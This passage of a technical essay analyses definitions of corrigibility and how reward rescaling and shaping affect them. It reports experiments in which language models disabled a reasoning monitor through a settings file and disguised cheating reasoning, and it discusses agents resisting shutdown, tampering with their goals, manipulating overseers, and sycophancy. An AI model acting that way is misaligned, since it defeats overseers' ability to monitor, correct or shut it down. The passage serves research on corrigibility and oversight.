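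Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent earned a reward of 32 for reaching a goal and had to cross two tiles, each of which shut it down with probability 0.9. Only one tile was a proper channel for shutdown. The agent could press a button to disable either tile, and most versions could also reject a shutdown from the proper tile. Hudson trained each version 64 times.

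| Agent | Accepted shutdown, both tiles on | Accepted shutdown, only proper tile on | Disabled proper tile, both tiles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal, δ = 8 | 89% | 92% | 3% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutdown | 9% | 9% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutdown | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| Unable to reject shutdown | 0% | 2% | 63% |
| Ordinary agent | 6% | 8% | 11% |

Because the tile sent a signal only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every shutdown. They also reached the goal in every run where both tiles were off from the start. The option to reject matters because most agents without it disabled the tile, as the fourth row shows.

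An agent that maximised its reward would choose 128 for shutting down over 32 for reaching the goal, but the agents in the second row rarely shut down. They had begun with 512 practice episodes in which they rejected shutdown, and later training evidently didn't overcome that. The experiment therefore measures how easily agents learn from each reward as well as which action earns the most reward. In theory, the effect of these rewards also depends on scale, as it does for any fixed shutdown reward.

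In the second gridworld, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked. Picking a supervised unripe fruit had a 0.9 probability of triggering an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. With δ = 2, agents accepted an update in 98% of test runs when fruit covered 60% or 40% of the available squares, and in 95% when it covered 20%. With a reward of 64 for accepting updates, the acceptance rate was similar when fruit was plentiful, at 96%, but fell to 74% when fruit was scarce. Agents that couldn't reject updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit. In the densest environment, they picked 0.3 of them per run, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents.

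The revised paper adds a test on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson told them to cheat on 64 programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, while another model monitored their reasoning for signs of cheating. The models could disable the monitor by writing to a settings file. When their stated goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, they disabled it on 87.5%, 32.8% and 100% of tasks respectively. Hudson then told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it. The rates fell to 3.1%, 0% and 0%, and the models cheated about as often as before. Kimi-K2.5 had disguised its reasoning in 47% of the cases where it cheated, and it stopped doing this after the change in instructions.

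These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence for the theory. The second prompt tells the models not to disable the monitor, so they may just have followed an instruction. The test also involves no reward function or δ, so it can't show how the transformation behaves under rescaling.

### Rewards that mention the goal

Hudson's theorem covers *basic* goals, whose rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has. Shaping can introduce this dependence without changing behaviour. For example, suppose γ is 0.9, changes of goal are permanent, and the potential is 10 while the agent has its initial goal and 0 afterwards. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to each step in which the agent keeps its goal, −10 to the step in which it loses it, and nothing after that. Accepting an update therefore reduces the reward for that step by 9 more than keeping the goal does. But an agent that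 never accepts an update loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total, the same as an agent that accepts one immediately.

Hudson states that only basic goals can be made corrigible, which is too strict. The shaped goal isn't basic, but its transformation still works because every Q-value in a given state falls by the same amount. The theorem could instead require only that the goal be equivalent to a basic one. That would still exclude a goal that rewards the agent with 1 for every step it keeps its goal, since this reward changes which policies are best.

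A related definition concerns agents that change their own goals. For example, an agent that has learned to value high rewards for their own sake might rewrite its goal to make them easy to get. Hudson's formula caps the total R + γV after each action at what it would have been if the goal had stayed the same. A goal *incentivises tampering* if this cap changes which actions are optimal. Shaping lowers both totals by Φ(s), so it doesn't change whether a goal incentivises tampering, even when the potential depends on the goal. Rescaling doesn't change this either, because it multiplies both totals by the same factor.

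Hudson also describes the test more loosely, as capping the *value* of a state at the value of an identical state with the original goal. This version omits the immediate reward, so it loses the invariance. For example, suppose γ = 1/2 and an honest action is worth 5 in total. Tampering gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 16, which would have been worth 8 with the original goal.

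| Potential after tampering | Reward | Next value | Total | Total under the formula | Total if only value is capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The agent tampers in both rows, because 8 is more than 5. The formula detects this both times by lowering the total to 4. With shaping, capping only the value has no effect, because 6 is already below 8, so the tampering goes undetected. A potential that doesn't depend on the agent's goal wouldn't cause this problem, because the two states would have the same potential.

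Hudson proves that the transformed goal doesn't incentivise tampering, even if the agent has learned incorrect values for states with other goals. The transformed reward doesn't depend on the next state, so training can give it after the agent chooses an action but before the agent carries it out, when the action can't yet have changed the agent's goal. The same timing removes the agent's incentive to manipulate its own beliefs, a problem that Soares and colleagues found with utility indifference.

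### Which corrections an agent allows

In *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) defines corrigibility relative to the new policy that people want to install. In the example, an agent can end up at A, B or C after ten steps and is rewarded only for where it ends up. The agent can disable correction with its first action and then move freely. If it does anything else first, people replace its policy with one that goes to A. The agent is *weakly corrigible* to the new policy if at least one of its optimal policies leaves correction enabled, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do.

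Suppose the rewards are 3 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C. The agent is weakly corrigible to the policy that goes to A, because it gets 3 whether it allows correction or disables it and goes to A by itself. It isn't strictly corrigible, because disabling correction is also optimal. If people wanted to send it to B or C, it would disable correction.

In general, the agent is weakly corrigible to a policy only if that policy already takes it to a place with the highest reward. It can be weakly corrigible to all three policies only if all three rewards are equal, and then it has no reason to prefer one policy to another. It cannot be strictly corrigible to even one policy.

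This result still holds after rescaling, or after shaping that follows the rule for terminal states, because it depends only on the ranking of the final rewards.

The result assumes that the reward depends on the place but not on whether people corrected the agent. If every outcome in which people correct the agent instead has a higher reward than every outcome in which they don't, the agent is strictly corrigible to all three policies. But if people had no plans to correct the agent, it would try to manipulate them into correcting it. Turner concludes that a fixed ranking of final states can't produce the behaviour we want both when people plan to correct the agent and when they don't.

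A commenter on the post objected that a reward function can depend on the whole history of an episode. A penalty for disabling correction would then make the agent strictly corrigible to all three policies. In the example, any penalty above 2 is enough, since 2 is the most the agent could gain by going to A instead of accepting a correction. Turner had called this kind of penalty "a hacky prohibition". The commenter replied that the result may show such prohibitions are necessary, because corrigibility is more about the methods an agent uses than the state it ends up in.

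I think the commenter is right about what the proof covers. The prohibition still depends on the scale of the final rewards, as any fixed penalty does. It also does not rule out other kinds of influence, such as persuading people to choose the correction the agent prefers.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) avoids Turner's result because its penalty depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing. If people would send the agent to A after it did nothing, disabling correction changes which auxiliary goals the agent can achieve, so the penalty discourages disabling it. The same is true if they would send it to C. AUP can also make an agent allow shutdown without giving it a reason to shut itself down, but Turner says this works only in the narrow range of situations where doing nothing leads to immediate shutdown.

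Like other penalties with an inaction baseline, this one depends on shaping. If an auxiliary goal is worth 0 after shutdown and 5 after the agent disables the switch, a shaping potential of 5 in the states where the switch is disabled lowers the penalty from 5 to 0.

In 2023, Turner added a note calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Real policies aren't optimal, and training usually uses rewards to adjust a network, which doesn't have to adopt the reward function as its goal. The same objection applies to Hudson's definition. Hudson answers that training on the transformed reward reinforces accepting updates at every step, so it should encourage corrigible behaviour even in a model that isn't pursuing a goal.

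### Counting the policies people can install

Turner has also proposed a measure of corrigibility that, like empowerment, doesn't use rewards. It asks how much people's behaviour now can determine the AI's policy at a later time n:

corrigibility = max I(human policy now; AI policy at time n).

Here, I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies that people can follow. When the effects of people's actions are certain, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of AI policies they can bring about. It is 3 bits if they can install any of eight policies, and 0 if the AI disables the controls or manipulates everyone into installing the same policy.

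Rescaling and shaping can't change this number, but the number depends on which policies count as different. Suppose people can send one AI to any of four destinations, which gives 2 bits. They can send another AI to only two destinations, but can also choose among eight colours for its status light. That gives 16 policies and 4 bits, so the second AI counts as more corrigible. The ranking would reverse if policies that lead to the same destination counted as one, but someone has to decide that the colour doesn't matter. Counts of states had the same problem in Thorstad's Dreamland.

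The measure also does not account for what the AI does under its new policy or how it treats the people who chose it. Turner points out that an AI could score highly by killing a person just before adopting the policy that person requested. An AI that always did the opposite of what people asked could also score highly. Turner therefore warns against having a capable AI maximise the measure.

### Strict priorities and large weights

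Designers who want corrigibility to outweigh the task can rank the two instead of adding them up. Nayebi's version of AUP belongs to a set of five utilities for an agent in the off-switch game. In order of priority, they are:

- *Deference*: 1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off
- *Switch access*: from −1 to 0, depending on how much the agent changes the chance that the switch works
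- *Truthfulness*: 1 if all of its messages are true, and −1 otherwise
- *Low impact*: from −1 to 0, the AUP penalty
- *Task*: from −B to B

Under a strict ranking, the agent compares two options by deference first and uses each later utility only to break ties. Rescaling the utilities separately doesn't change this ranking, and the same is true of the lexical priority that Benavoli and colleagues propose for shutdown. In general, no ordinary utility function can represent such a ranking, because any chance of disobedience, however small, makes a mixture worse than certain obedience, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition.

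Nayebi calls the combination "lexicographic", but the theorems use a weighted sum. The 2026 workshop version explains that the utilities are "linearly combined" and that Nayebi relies on gaps between the weights to enforce the ranking. If the weights are α₁ to α₅ in order of priority, the conditions for a single round are

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅.

The weights must also decrease from α₁ to α₅, and α₄ must be more than 2B/|c| times α₅, which is the earlier condition on the impact penalty. With B = 1 and c = −0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet all the conditions.

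Suppose an agent can act or wait, and the human will switch it off if it waits. The task utility is 1 if the agent acts and −1 if the human switches it off. Acting would disable the switch and have the largest possible impact. Both options involve only true messages.

| Task utility | Waiting | Acting | Weighted sum favours | Strict ranking favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 + 0 + 6 + 0 − 1 = 15 | −10 − 7 + 6 − 5 + 1 = −15 | Waiting | Waiting |
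| Multiplied by 20 | 10 + 0 + 6 + 0 − 20 = −4 | −10 − 7 + 6 − 5 + 20 = 4 | Acting | Waiting |

The second row violates the conditions because B is now 20. A weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking only if each utility has a known bound, and the weights have to change when the bounds do. Nayebi's proof uses these bounds to show that switching from acting to waiting gains at least 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅. With the original task utility this is 20 − 12 − 5 − 2 = 1, so waiting scores higher even in the worst case.

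Nayebi notes that designers can scale or clip the task utility to keep it within a chosen range. Scaling it back to between −1 and 1 undoes the multiplication by 20. Clipping it to that range would make outcomes worth 3 and 20 both count as 1, so the agent would no longer prefer the better one.

Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all the criteria of Soares and colleagues in a class of environments where catastrophic states have positive rewards, and presents the five utilities as a way around this result. Their weighted sum is still a single reward function, so it avoids the result through the content of the new terms. For instance, the deference term can make the reward for an unapproved action in a catastrophic state negative, whereas the proof assumes it is positive.

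Over several rounds, the agent might give up deference now for larger rewards later. Nayebi rules this out by requiring the worst-case gain from waiting to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest possible size of the reward in one round. The gain is less than 2α₁ and M is at least α₁, so no choice of weights satisfies the condition when γ is 1/2 or more. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards in that case, but clipping every round's reward to a smaller range also reduces the possible gain from waiting, so the condition still fails for typical discount factors, such as the 0.95 in Hudson's original gridworld goals.

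A strict ranking of the discounted totals wouldn't need this condition, but the agent's behavior would then depend on the zero point of the deference utility. If the agent gets 1 for every round in which it waits and 0 after shutdown, it has a reason to stay on. With γ = 0.4, waiting forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, while waiting once and then being switched off is worth 1. Since deference ranks first, the agent would choose messages that make people less likely to switch it off. Changing the deference utility to 0 for waiting and −2 for the other two moves would remove this incentive without affecting the choice in any single round.

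## Agents that do not optimise perfectly

An optimal agent always prefers an action worth 10 to one worth 9.99, so a definition based on optimal actions can ignore how small the difference is. Real agents make mistakes, explore, and stop training before they are optimal. The size of the difference often affects what they do, so some changes to the reward function are harmless only if the agent is optimal.

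### Softmax agents

A common model of an imperfect agent is the *softmax* or *Boltzmann-rational* policy. It takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(A\*(s, a)/β),

where A\* is the optimal advantage and the *temperature* β sets how random the choices are. (Many papers use the inverse temperature, 1/β.) The noisy human in the off-switch game chose in this way.

If two actions differ in value by 1 and β is 1, the agent takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Multiplying the reward by 10 makes the difference 10 and raises the probability above 0.9999. An optimal agent always takes the better action in both cases.

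Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, two reward functions give the same softmax policy exactly when they differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution, which keeps each action's expected reward the same. Rescaling is no longer harmless. The same theorem covers *entropy-regularised* agents, which get a bonus for randomness. For them, the value of a state is

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

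instead of the highest Q-value. If shaping lowers every Q-value in s by Φ(s), this V(s) also falls by Φ(s), so the shaping terms cancel as they do for an optimal agent.

Rescaling the reward can change a softmax agent's range-normalised regret. In the five-state environment with its original reward, a softmax agent with β = 1 goes to D 38% of the time, and its regret is about 16% of the range. Multiplying the reward by 10 lowers its normalised regret to 0.2%. Dividing by the range removes the reward's unit as long as the policy stays fixed, but this agent's policy changes when the reward is rescaled.

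Rescaling can even change which action an agent prefers. With the reward from the section on means and ends (1 at A, 0.6 at D and 0 elsewhere), going to D is worth 0.6, and going to H and then A is worth 0.5. An entropy-regularised agent with β = 1 gets a bonus for choosing randomly at H, which raises the value of going there to ½ log(e + 1), or about 0.66. It therefore goes to H slightly more often than to D. If the reward is 10 times larger, the bonus hardly matters and the agent goes to D 73% of the time. Anyone who took a preference for H as a sign that the agent likes to keep its options open would reach opposite conclusions at the two scales.

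### Language models and the drift penalty

Developers often train language models to maximise a reward while penalising them for drifting from a *reference model*, usually the model they started with. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y)[R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where y is a response and π and π_ref are its probabilities under the trained and reference models. The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of π from π_ref. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

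To find the optimum, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for R(y) gives β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the same formula.

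Suppose the reference model gives a good response, worth 1, with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives a bad one, worth 0.

| Change | β | Probability of the good response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 23% |
| Add 5 to both rewards | 1 | 23% |
| Multiply both rewards by 10 | 1 | 99.96% |
| No change to rewards, smaller penalty | 0.1 | 99.96% |
| Multiply both rewards by 10 | 10 | 23% |

Adding a constant to the reward for every response to a prompt doesn't change the response probabilities, even if the constant differs between prompts. It multiplies each response's unnormalised probability and their sum, Z, by the same factor, which cancels. Multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

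Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that when a model writes its answer in several steps, each with its own reward, and the penalty weight is fixed, all step-by-step rewards with the same optimal policy differ only by a shaping term.

The scale of the reward can also determine whether training makes a model better or worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that as the reward counts for more relative to the penalty, a few rare responses with very high rewards can dominate. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistake half the time. Corrections always get a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing responses get 0, and the rest are charming and get 2.5. With β = 1, training lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 44%. If we double every reward, training raises it to 68%. An optimal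 agent with no penalty would give a charming response at either scale.

Rescaling the reward separately for each prompt gives each prompt its own β. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use this to train models that will get several attempts at a problem. They prove that maximising the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with the usual penalty, has the same optimum as ordinary training with the reward for success multiplied by

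k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹,

where p is the optimal model's success rate on that prompt. With k = 4, the factor is 0.004 for a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 2.9 for one it solves 10% of the time. An agent that optimised perfectly would answer every problem correctly with or without these factors. In experiments with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters on a 2026 mathematics competition, training with k above 1 usually gave up some of the improvement on single attempts, but did better than ordinary training when the models had many attempts.

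### What noisy comparisons reveal

The rewards in this kind of training often come from people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual *Bradley–Terry* model says that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)),

where β is now the person's noise level. If the person prefers y₁ 73% of the time, the rewards differ by β, and if the figure is 88%, they differ by 2β.

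Noisy choices therefore provide information that perfect choices would not. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 5 to one person and 0, 4 and 5 to another. If neither makes mistakes, they answer every comparison between two of these outcomes the same way. With β = 1, the first prefers the middle outcome to the worst 73% of the time and the second 98% of the time. The difference matters when results are uncertain, because only the first should prefer an even chance of the best or worst outcome to getting the middle one for certain.

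Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour, including single steps and empty stretches, determine the reward for every possible move. Comparisons without noise never reveal the reward's scale. The result for noisy comparisons requires unlimited data, noise of exactly the assumed form, and a known value for the noise parameter β.

Fixing β at 1 sets the reward's scale by assumption, as it did in the off-switch game. Suppose two annotators agree that one response is better by 1, but one is careful (β = 0.5) and the other careless (β = 2). They choose the better response 88% and 62% of the time, so a method that assumes β = 1 infers differences of 2 and 0.5. If we train a model on each inferred reward, with a penalty weight of 1 and a reference model that gives the two responses equally often, the trained models also give the better response 88%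 and 62% of the time. The second model reproduces the careless annotator's error rate, even though both annotators have the same preferences.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine a constant added to all their rewards, but that constant doesn't affect the trained model. The reward's scale does affect the model, and the comparisons determine it only relative to the annotator's noise.

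### The same end point by a different path

The agents considered so far have fixed imperfections. A learning agent's behaviour changes during training, and shaping can affect how it behaves along the way even when it does not change the final policy.

Wiewiora proved that shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the starting estimates in a learner's table of Q-values. Suppose γ is 1/2, and a step with a reward of 1 leads from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 6. Shaping adds ½ × 6 − 2 = 1 to the reward, so an agent whose estimates start at 0 corrects its estimate by 1 + 1 = 2. Without shaping, an agent whose estimates start at the potentials corrects its estimate by 1 + ½ × 6 − 2, which is also 2. The proof repeats this calculation for every later step.

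The starting estimates don't affect what a successful learner eventually learns, but they can greatly affect how long it takes. Wiewiora notes that if they are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the environment. High estimates avoid this in deterministic environments because they make untried actions look attractive. Even the ideal potential, V\*, needs suitable starting estimates. It makes the best action in each state worth 0 and all others less, so if estimates start at 0, an untried bad action looks as good as the best one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends starting slightly below 0.

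The same equivalence suggests why a constant shift can be harmful. Adding 1 to the reward at every step is shaping with a potential of −1/(1 − γ) in every state. With γ = 0.99, an agent that gets the extra reward and starts with value estimates of 0 learns exactly like one that doesn't get it and starts with estimates of −100. After one step, the action it tried looks better than the alternatives, so it may keep repeating that action.

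Something similar happens with neural networks, which Wiewiora's proof doesn't cover. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested five standard algorithms on simulated robot tasks and Atari games that never end, with ten runs of 3 to 5 million steps for each. All five did poorly when every reward included the same offset. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward made them insensitive to the offset. *Reward Centering* (2024) had already found this in smaller tests.

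Adding a constant to the reward can also matter when an agent learns from another policy's data. Suppose there are two actions, both worth 0, and the old policy took action a 90% of the time while the new one takes it 50% of the time. Adding 1 to both rewards makes a simple learner reinforce every action in the data. Since a appears more often, the learner moves towards it and starts to copy the old policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that such a shift can be useful, because it makes the learner cautious about actions that the data rarely include.

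### Reward variance in language-model training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives similar rewards to the responses a language model is likely to produce, training is slow, however accurately the reward model ranks them. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of these rewards to the power −1/3. Dividing all rewards by 10 divides the variance by 100, so this minimum time grows by a factor of about 4.6.

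In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several reward models and used another reward model as the "true" reward. One of the reward models ranked responses in the same order as the true reward but compressed the differences between their scores. The table shows four of the seven rewards. Accuracy is the share of pairs of the language model's own responses that a reward ranked correctly.

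| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the language model's own responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. Across all the rewards, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell, so high variance is an advantage mainly in short runs.

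Razin and colleagues first put all the rewards on a common scale, so their experiment doesn't test rescaling directly. Compressing the reward differences unevenly also changes how the reward ranks policies that mix several responses, so the compressed reward isn't equivalent to the true one. The effect of pure rescaling follows from the theorem instead.

One popular algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number then has almost no effect, even if the constant and the multiplier differ between prompts. But the division also removes information about how large the differences between rewards were. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026)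 gives the example of rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 in one group and 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 in another, which become nearly identical. In its test with graded rewards, training improved faster without the division.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, describes a much worse failure. Wang trained a model with 4 billion parameters to do household tasks in a text game, with a reward of 10 for success. An added bonus, equal to 0.1 times the change in how accurately the model predicted its next observation, could total at most 0.1 per episode. The success rate was 49.5% without the bonus and 1.0% with it, as the model learned to stay where everything was predictable.

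When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining differences in reward came from the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation magnified them. The division also cancelled out the size of the bonus, so runs with a bonus 3 or 10 times smaller collapsed too. Without the division, the model succeeded 51.6% of the time. Wang notes that the theorem of Ng and his co-authors doesn't apply because the potential depended on the model's own predictions. But even a fixed potential could affect training, because this version of GRPO compares the rewards of individual steps. The division makes training invariant to rescaling but magnifies a shaping-like term that would otherwise be negligible.

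Removing the division isn't always safe. *GDPO* (2026) reports tool-calling tests on models trained with two rewards at once. Averaged over five runs, 76% of answers were correctly formatted with the division and 0% without it.

### Stating the scale

A definition of alignment may be invariant for optimal agents and still be of little use for predicting what a trained agent does until someone specifies the scale of the reward. Hudson's definition of corrigibility is one such definition. In the off-switch example, the transformed goal gave 11 for starting the task and accepting requests, and 9 or 10 for the other options. A softmax agent with β = 1 behaves as follows.

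| Rewards | Unplugs the switch | Accepts requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal, δ = 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Original goal × 10, δ = 1 | 0.005% | 73% |
| Original goal × 10, δ = 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

The goal is corrigible in every row, but few people would trust the agent in the first.

Optimality probability has the same limitation. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, going to H is optimal with probability 7/12 at any reward scale. But a softmax agent goes to H with an average probability close to 1/2 when the rewards are much smaller than β, and close to 7/12 when they are much larger.

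The simplest remedy is to measure rewards in units of β, since multiplying rewards and β by the same number leaves a softmax or KL-penalised policy unchanged. "This agent accepts shutdown when the bonus is at least 10β" means the same thing whether rewards are in dollars or cents. For an agent still in training, specifying β isn't enough, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its starting point, how long it trains and how the algorithm normalises rewards. A definition applied to such an agent should either specify these details or use the agent's measured behaviour.

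### Is the reward function the agent's goal?

Turner makes a more fundamental objection, that a trained network need not adopt its reward function as its goal. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the reward multiplies an update that makes the action just taken more likely, so doubling every reward is the same as doubling the learning rate. On this view, rewards shape the network's habits, but the network need not represent reward or pursue it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may develop goals involving rubbish, bins or tidy rooms. Similarly, evolution selected animals for having descendants, but most animals pursue food and mates instead.

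If this is right, two equivalent rewards are different training schedules that may produce networks with different goals, so the test loses its justification for such agents. Wang's experiment gives the view some support, because a network that maximised its total reward would never have given up a reward of 10 for a bonus of at most 0.1. But the network may have been pursuing the normalised reward that the algorithm used, so the result doesn't show that trained networks ignore reward.

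Other agents fit the view less well. An agent designed to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward does pursue reward. Language models have already learned about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce plans to get high scores from the grader. How often this happens has to be measured, because it can't be derived from an invariance proof.

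The objection affects POWER and the definitions of corrigibility based on optimal actions more than it affects regret. Those definitions use a reward function to predict what an agent will seek or resist, so applying them to a trained network would first require inferring its goal from its behaviour. If the network's choices are consistent enough to have a utility function, that function also has no natural zero or unit, and the test applies to the inferred goal instead of the reward used in training. Regret compares what a policy achieves with what someone wanted, so it applies whatever the network's goal is, and the unit of the true reward still matters.
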